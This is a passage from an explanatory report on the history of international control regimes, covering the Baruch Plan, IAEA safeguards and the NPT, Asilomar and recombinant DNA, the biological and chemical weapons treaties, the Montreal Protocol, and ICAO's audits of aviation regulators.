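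According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side gave any ground in the six months after Baruch's speech, but Soviet cables show that Moscow made one small concession. In Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway writes that a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Moscow in October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any checking at all. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to let him propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system, and Stalin agreed two days later. The concession was much smaller than it seemed, because the Soviet Union could have used its veto in the Security Council.

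On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and it never came into force.

### Why did the talks fail?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the attempt failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. The simplest is that Stalin wanted a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Gromyko's recollection is late, but nothing in the cables contradicts it. Holloway reads the cables as evidence that Stalin cared about the negotiations, though not necessarily about reaching an agreement.

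The United States was hardly more willing than the Soviet Union to accept international control. Its army was shrinking, and many officials saw the bomb as the only way to defend Western Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Stalin therefore never received an offer that would have required the United States to give up much, though he would probably have refused one.

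The order of steps was a harder problem, because it would have divided even governments that sincerely wanted an agreement. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, what the Americans didn't know about its science and what they didn't know about its uranium. The Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Inspection made this worse, because any search thorough enough to convince the Americans that there was no secret bomb programme would also have shown them where to strike. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have satisfied both sides.

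Secrecy mainly harmed policymaking in Washington. The public believed there was a single "atomic secret" that the government could guard, although scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was already public. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. If he was right, the United States would lose little by letting the talks fail. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners.

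The role of mistrust is harder to separate from the other factors. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and Soviet spies had already penetrated the bomb project. These were real conflicts of interest that better communication would not have removed. Zaidi and Dafoe think control might have succeeded only in a very different world, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two powers had been equally strong. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one. The number of nuclear bombs worldwide grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

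### The agency and the treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the UN that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for peaceful uses. Countries transferred very little uranium this way, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. Its design was close to the one that Lilienthal's consultants had dismissed. National governments and companies own the mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and the agency inspects them.

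The IAEA also has to promote nuclear energy. This role persuaded poorer countries to join, and it also spread knowledge of the technology. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied after India promised to use it peacefully. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club that restricts sales of sensitive equipment.

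In its early years the agency could inspect only the equipment and material that a government had agreed to put under its supervision, usually because a supplier insisted. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, extended inspection to everything a non-nuclear member declared. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept the agency's inspections. In return they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

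India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. Many members complain that the five recognised nuclear states have not kept their commitment to pursue disarmament. The world's stock of warheads did fall from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but this owed more to agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War than to the NPT. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The NPT was probably also possible only because it was unequal. It let five states keep their bombs for an indefinite period, whereas the Baruch Plan had asked the strongest state, the United States, to give up its bombs eventually.

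### How safeguards work

In nuclear law, safeguards are the accounting and inspections used to check that material is not going to weapons. A government that joins the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons first lists all its nuclear material and describes the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors visit to check the list, and after that the government reports every change.

The agency then treats each plant rather like a bank branch. At regular intervals the operator stops work, measures everything on the site and closes the books:

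Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 50 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If the operator measures 89.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to decide whether this is theft or measurement error. They take their own samples, weigh containers and compare the plant's records with those of its suppliers and customers. Between visits, cameras and tamper-proof seals show whether anyone has opened a store.

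The agency judges missing material against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need much less than the agency's figure for either material. The agency aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a government could quickly turn them into a weapon. It allows about a year for the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel, which would need much more work.

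Accounting works well for items inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel rods. It works much less well at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel and extracts the plutonium. If such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore balances the accounts more often there and relies more on cameras and on inspectors present while the plant runs. Even so, it can't be sure of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium from the figures alone.

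The whole system is fairly small. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about ten days per facility, far less than the 1946 estimate, which required 300 full-time inspectors for one plant. Cameras, seals, laboratory tests and the small size of many sites explain part of the difference. Lilienthal's consultants also wanted near certainty, whereas the agency tries to make cheating risky enough to deter it.

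If the inspectors find a serious breach, they report it to the director general, who takes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The board can cut off technical help and suspend a country's privileges. It can also refer the case to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force, unless a permanent member uses its veto. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the agency inspects and evaluates but has no authority to intervene directly, so enforcement depends mostly on the great powers.

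### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Iraq was an NPT member in good standing during the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its declared reactor fuel and found nothing missing. The accounts they checked were accurate but covered only what Iraq had chosen to declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at the same research centre they had been visiting for years. In 1990 Iraq had also begun a rushed plan to make a bomb from the fuel under safeguards, hoping to finish between inspections.

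Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must declare far more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site, and can collect dust to check for traces of undeclared work. This brought the agency somewhat closer to what Lilienthal's consultants had wanted, because inspectors no longer rely only on accounting records. However, the protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have brought it into force, and the countries that cause most concern have often refused it or stopped applying it.

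The agency detected North Korea's false declaration, but enforcement failed. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Chemical analysis showed that it had separated plutonium several times. The agency asked to inspect two waste sites, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the board referred the case to the Security Council, which did little because China opposed sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the programme from 1994 until 2002, when the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, 13 years after the agency had reported it. It is the only country that has joined the treaty, left it and built nuclear weapons.

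In Syria the agency missed the site altogether. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern desert, and American officials said the following year that it had been an unfinished reactor built with North Korean help. Syria cleared the rubble before inspectors arrived. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and its board referred Syria to the Security Council. The council took no action because Russia and China were opposed.

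### Iran

Iran began enriching uranium in secret, and an exiled opposition group exposed its main plant in 2002. Inspections confirmed the breach, and the board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions, and long negotiations led to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and unusually close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The deal also addressed Baruch's concern that a veto could protect a violator. If any of the main parties complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them off.

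The agency kept reporting that Iran was observing the limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions. Wasil notes that the Trump administration thought the deal too generous and its inspections too weak. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). A bomb usually needs about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by 60%. At 60%, the stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities.

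Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, on the day that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. The United States joined the strikes, and the IAEA withdrew its staff by the end of the month. It has had no access to the bombed sites since. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany used the automatic procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal to bring back UN sanctions, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, and the sanctions did not restore the inspectors' access. A second war began in February 2026.

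In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council again, for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month, but no other facility. In a report of 13 November, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran rebuilding the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

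The governments disagree about who is to blame. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the IAEA board on 19 November. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Iran says it will not readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has ended for good and the United States has met its demands.

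Iran is still legally required to admit inspectors after being bombed. But its position resembles the Soviet Union's in 1946. A country that expects an attack has an obvious reason not to let anyone record what has survived and where it is. Inspections may have added little to Iran's danger, since Israel and the United States had their own intelligence, but inspections did not protect Iran either. The Security Council is unlikely to settle the matter. In October, Russia and China voted against even putting Iran on the agenda. They lost by 11 votes to two and could not veto the decision because it was procedural, but they could veto any new sanctions.

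### Who or what held the numbers down?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy forecast that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but the decade ended with about seven. He was arguing for a test ban, so he had reason to choose an alarming figure. Still, roughly 30 governments have looked into building a bomb, and only ten have built one. The tenth, South Africa, made six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors then checked its records and found no sign that it had kept any.

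Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by signing, so their restraint can't be credited to the treaty. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by comparing members with states that had similar reasons to join or stay away. They found that membership did make a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But only a few dozen countries have ever been plausible candidates to do so, so such results depend heavily on how researchers classify a small number of cases.

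In several of those cases, the pressure clearly came from the United States. South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s and gave it up after the United States threatened their security alliance. Taiwan stopped twice, in the 1970s and in 1988, when American officials made it close a research reactor. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection and had much to lose by offending the United States. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, argued in 2014 that sanctions look less effective than they are. Since the late 1970s, countries that depended on American trade and aid have mostly avoided starting a programme, so the visible cases are the countries that had little to lose, such as North Korea.

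Cost and difficulty mattered too. Sweden spent years preparing to build a bomb, then decided in the 1960s that the money would be better spent on conventional forces. Libya bought enrichment equipment on the black market and hid its programme from the IAEA, but made little progress. It gave up the programme in 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States, whose intelligence services had found centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Tripoli.

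The IAEA contributed most visibly by producing findings that governments could act on. Without its measurements in 1992, the United States would have had a much weaker case against North Korea, and the 2015 deal with Iran depended on trust in its inspectors. Inspection also lets countries show that they are not building weapons, which may stop a neighbour from building a bomb out of fear. Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes until they agreed in 1991 to inspect each other through a joint agency, with the IAEA checking as well. Democratic governments had already replaced the military regimes in both countries, so inspection probably secured the reconciliation rather than causing it.

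Good evidence does not always persuade a powerful state. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and its own search teams later reached the same conclusion as the inspectors.

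On balance, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty made secret weapons programmes slower and easier to expose, but alliances and American pressure did more to dissuade the countries most tempted to build nuclear weapons. That makes the restraint less secure than the treaty's long membership list suggests, because an ally that loses confidence in Washington has to reconsider going without them. In a survey the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published in 2022, 71% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

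## What do the rules on biology, chemical weapons and ozone show?

Few governments that had the bomb were willing to give it up, so the nuclear record may be a better guide to the bomb than to international control in general. Over the same decades, scientists and governments tried to control gene splicing, biological weapons, chemical weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer. The ozone treaty achieved almost everything its negotiators wanted, but the ban on biological weapons failed to stop the largest programme ever to make them.

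### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked him in 1971 what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest work until an international meeting could discuss it. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

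About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Nobody had fallen ill, and the likelihood of an accident was unknown. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to lift the pause without new rules. The meeting decided to let most of the work resume under safeguards that matched the estimated risk. Lawyers there had warned that laboratories might have to pay damages if something went wrong, which probably helped the others to agree.

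The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which Berg and four colleagues drafted, describes four levels of containment. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering when leaving. The scientists also planned to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend only on physical barriers and careful work. They still wanted to defer a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes or copying genes for toxins. They expected some of their fears to prove exaggerated, and recommended starting with strict standards and reassessing them regularly.

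In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar proposals. Local committees at each institution reviewed experiments, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose federal money. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grants after using recombinant DNA on two patients in 1980 without approval. He had treated them in Israel and Italy, so the NIH could punish him only because he depended on American funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though most said they would follow them. Britain set up its own advisory group, and other countries wrote similar rules without a treaty.

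The NIH began loosening its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Researchers had tested some of the original fears. In one experiment, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which rarely became infected. No known epidemic has come from ordinary gene splicing in the decades since. This can't show that the containment rules prevented a disaster, because the hazard seems to have been much smaller than Berg and his colleagues feared. But the episode does show that a small profession can pause experiments for several months and that a regulator can relax its rules as evidence arrives.

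In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, about 300 people met at Asilomar, this time including security specialists, ethicists and social scientists. The 1975 organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, but the 2025 organisers made weapons a main theme. Participants issued separate appeals instead of one agreed statement. Much of the discussion concerned "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. In December 2024, 38 scientists had advised against creating them, a warning much like the one scientists issued in 1974.

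The anniversary also revived an old complaint by Sheila Jasanoff and other scholars of science policy that the scientists of 1975 decided for themselves which risks counted. The complaint is fair, although a broader meeting might not have agreed on anything in four days. A greater obstacle to repeating Asilomar is that far more biologists now work for companies or in countries that no single funding agency can influence.

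### Biological weapons

Soviet scientists attended the 1975 Asilomar meeting while their government was building a secret organisation, Biopreparat, to make weapons using the new genetics. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had helped to write, came into force a month after the meeting.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought such weapons unreliable on the battlefield and feared they would give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. Britain proposed a treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text by leaving out inspections. The Soviet Union opposed inspections, and the United States did not consider them essential for a weapon it had already renounced. Members of the treaty may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification.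 A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and produced anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they had no right to visit the plant, and some independent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, partly because they did not want to weaken him. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Russia allowed some visits until the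 arrangement collapsed a few years later. The Soviet Union had broken the treaty for nearly two decades and faced almost no penalty.

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the US government rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat but might expose commercial secrets and American defensive research. The argument about cheating had some force, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a small sample within days and destroy it just as quickly, and the same equipment makes vaccines. But inspections can be useful even if they never find a weapon, because a government that must explain a large, heavily guarded fermentation plant risks exposure. The Soviet Union never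 had to consider that risk. Several other governments also disliked parts of the draft, but they did not have to say so once the United States had rejected it.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no independent inspection body, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). Russia made the first formal complaint under the treaty to the Security Council in 2022, accusing the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

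In 2022, members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), one of an observer's accounts of the talks. After another session in August 2026, negotiators had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

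Even if the negotiations succeed, the results would be modest. The draft would create one mechanism to review scientific developments and another to help members with peaceful biology. The negotiators were mostly settling which topics future discussions of verification might cover. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that states remain deeply divided over transfers of materials and expertise. Some want easier access, while others want to keep their right to refuse sales that could help a weapons programme. Since the members decide by consensus, a few governments can hold up the whole package.

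### Chemical weapons

Armies used poison gas widely in the First World War, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens. By then the superpowers had less use for such weapons, because well-equipped soldiers had masks and protective suits. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The end of the Cold War also made it easier for both to accept foreign inspectors. Diplomats finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and it took effect in 1997, after 65 states had ratified it.

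Members must declare any chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, where they focus most on substances such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and less on bulk chemicals that industry needs. The 2027 budget covers 241 of these industrial inspections, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's November speech, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Around 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so inspectors would visit the average plant about once every 20 years, though they visit the most dangerous ones more often.

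If one member suspects another, it can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not. Wasil notes that inspectors can set out at 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop them only by a three-quarters vote. The host may cover sensitive equipment and take up to four and a half days to let the team onto the site. In the treaty's first 25 years, no government requested a challenge inspection. A search that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser, and a successful one might have revealed its intelligence sources. The threat of inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure this effect.

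The treaty also gave chemical companies a reason to support it. It has banned members from trading certain weapons ingredients with non-members since 2000, and American manufacturers lobbied for ratification partly to avoid losing sales. In 2023 only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not members.

The United States destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, completing the destruction of all stockpiles declared by members. These totalled 72,304 metric tonnes (OPCW, 2023). The United States had declared nearly 30,000 tonnes and Russia roughly 40,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven, mainly because burning or neutralising old nerve gas safely is slow and expensive. Other members accepted the delay because inspectors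 could see the work going on.

Syria, by contrast, joined under threat of force. In August 2013 a sarin attack on a suburb of Damascus killed more than 1,000 people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the following month and gave up its declared chemicals, which other countries destroyed. The inspectors soon found gaps in its declaration, and investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Chlorine is especially hard to control because cities use it to clean their water, so a treaty cannot ban it outright.

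Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN–OPCW investigation in 2017. The OPCW's members could act by majority vote, so in 2018 they gave its staff the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks. In April 2021 they also suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer, the first time any member had lost its vote. This was a mild penalty for gassing civilians. American, British and French air strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018 did the government more harm, but they did not make it reveal what it had hidden.

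The full extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme began to emerge only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, but OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) states that more than 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The new authorities are also investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. The Executive Council restored Syria's vote on 9 July, although the OPCW had reported in May that Syria had not completed any of the steps set in 2021 as conditions for restoring it. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) describes the decision as a reward for cooperation. Rewarding a government that did not commit the crimes is sensible, but the change of regime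 did far more than the suspension to produce that cooperation.

Britain now calls Russia the gravest threat to the treaty. It accuses Russia of using a nerve agent in England in 2018 and riot-control gas against Ukrainian troops. The treaty forbids the use of riot-control gas as a method of warfare. Russia denies breaking the treaty. It failed to win re-election to the Executive Council in 2023 but remains a member of the organisation.

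### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break off chlorine atoms. Each atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that required research but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

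Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone loss. They promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty could take effect once 11 parties representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no small group of countries could block it. Panels of scientists and engineers report regularly to its members on the ozone layer and on possible substitutes. A two-thirds majority can then tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. By 1992 the richer members had agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996.

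Each government reports its figures every year, using a simple formula:

Consumption = production + imports − exports

The formula counts what a country adds to its supply, so governments do not have to monitor millions of refrigerators. It also helped that relatively few companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had resisted regulation for years but supported an international limit from 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop production. It expected to sell the substitutes. HFCs, an early group of substitutes, did not damage the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the members agreed in 2016 to reduce them as well.

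The Montreal Protocol banned its members from buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and, from 1993, from selling CFCs to them. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that each country that joined gave the others more reason to join, because it shrank the market left to outsiders. Poorer countries had ten extra years to make the cuts, but India and China refused to join until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover the additional cost. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for new equipment and training.

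When Russia and several of its neighbours missed their targets in the 1990s, other members used pressure and funding to get their factories closed. A more serious breach came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Official reports showed no production, but the evidence came from measurements of the atmosphere, which did not depend on those reports. Researchers used data from air monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal plants, and emissions soon fell. China faced no formal penalty.

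Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it controls. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC use had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that it would lose two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. That growth rate is an assumption, and some countries would surely have acted without the treaty, but the treaty's benefit remains very large under much milder assumptions.

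| Case | What prompted action | Who had to agree | How others checked | What a breach cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' fear of an escape | Researchers, then national funders | Local review committees | Grants and reputation | Short pause, then rules that loosened |
| Biological weapons | Doubts about military value, fear of spread | The superpowers and Britain, then each member | No inspections | Almost nothing | Huge secret Soviet programme |
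| Chemical weapons | Use in war, end of the Cold War | 65 states to begin | Declarations and inspectors | Loss of vote, sometimes air strikes | Declared stocks destroyed, some hidden and used |
| Ozone | Evidence of damage | 11 parties with two-thirds of consumption | Trade figures and air measurements | Pressure, possible loss of trade | About 99% phase-out |

### Why did the results differ?

The simplest explanation is that states keep agreements when they have little to lose by doing so. DuPont had substitutes to sell, the superpowers no longer needed their nerve gas, and biologists gave up only a few months of work. Soviet generals valued biological weapons and kept them, and Assad used chemical weapons when he was fighting to survive. If that were all, the treaties would deserve little credit, but the ozone treaty changed what states had to lose. Refrigeration mattered a great deal to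 India and China, and they joined only after the members offered money and threatened to restrict trade.

The biological and chemical weapons treaties allow a closer comparison, because both ban a whole class of weapon but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. The Soviet Union hid a vast biological weapons programme for well over a decade, whereas the OPCW was questioning Syria's chemical declaration within months. Inspection therefore seems to make cheating more visible, though it did not stop Assad. The comparison is imperfect because nerve agents leave lasting chemical traces and an army needs tonnes of them, while germs can be grown from a tiny sample. The chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when Moscow was far more willing to admit foreigners. Biological inspectors might have found much less, but this was never tested because the 2001 draft failed.

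Voting rules had a clearer effect on the two weapons treaties than on the ozone treaty. Members of the chemical weapons treaty suspended Syria's voting rights by majority vote, over Russian and Chinese objections, while the need for consensus has left the biological weapons treaty without inspectors. The ozone treaty's members have in practice tightened its limits by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have discouraged governments from holding out. Majority voting has a limit, since a state that dislikes a decision can ignore it or leave the treaty. Russia has little influence in the chemical weapons organisation, but its Security Council veto still protects it and its allies from UN sanctions.

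We can't tell from the ozone case whether trade limits, money or substitutes mattered most, because all three arrived within about five years. Barrett's argument for trade limits is persuasive for exporters such as South Korea, while the fund better explains when India and China joined. Neither would have achieved much without substitutes for CFCs in refrigerators. American estimates from the time suggested that the United States would gain many times its costs by cutting CFCs, even if no other country did, because there would be fewer skin cancers, whereas no such calculation favoured giving up a valued weapon.

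The treaties also differ in how much cheating they can tolerate. Illegal CFC-11 production went on for years but probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. A single hidden batch of smallpox could start a pandemic, so a biological treaty with the same rate of compliance as the Montreal Protocol might still fail.

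## How do aviation and finance apply common standards across borders?

International rules for aviation and finance concern how to run those industries safely, whereas the treaties on weapons and ozone-damaging gases required states to give something up. No government wants to give up air travel or banking. In each industry, an international body writes common standards, and states turn them into national law and license their own firms. Neither body can fine a firm or close it down. The pressure to comply comes from other governments and foreign banks, which can shut firms out of markets they want to enter if their home country supervises them badly.

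### The Chicago Convention

In late 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to agree on rules for civil aviation after the war. The United States led the world in building aircraft and wanted few limits on where airlines could fly. Britain feared that American airlines would dominate, and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The two sides never settled this argument, and governments still negotiate landing rights mostly in pairs. Technical standards were less contentious. Fiorello La Guardia, an American delegate, joked that "everybody is against bad weather", and the newsletter Regroup Playbook notes that the technical subcommittees agreed on standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

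The Chicago Convention took effect in April 1947 and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. The convention's technical rules fill 19 annexes. Experts draft changes to them, governments comment, and the ICAO Council, made up of 36 elected states, adopts them by a two-thirds vote. A change then takes effect unless a majority of all members object. This usually takes about two years, and no parliament has to ratify the change.

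A state that finds a standard impracticable can file a "difference", which means telling ICAO how its own rules depart from the standard. It has 60 days to do so for a new amendment, and ICAO then informs the other members. The United States has filed many differences. But under another article of the convention, members have to accept each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the issuing state's requirements at least match ICAO's minimum. A state that opts out therefore risks having its aircraft and crews turned away. For decades the greater weakness was that many states failed to meet the standards and didn't report it.

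### Auditing the regulators

By 1992, ICAO members were openly worried that some governments could not supervise their airlines. ICAO began regular, mandatory audits in January 1999. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the auditors examine governments, not airlines or airports. They assess eight elements of oversight, including aviation law, inspector training, licensing and the state's ability to get problems fixed. ICAO (2025) reports that by January 2025 it had carried out audits or related checks in 187 states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic.

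ICAO publishes audit results, and if auditors find a serious danger that the government does not quickly correct, it also publishes a "significant safety concern". Otherwise it mainly offers help, which many governments need. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024* puts implementation of the standards on qualified technical staff at only about 63%. States can also ask for postponements, which delayed ten audits or related visits in that period.

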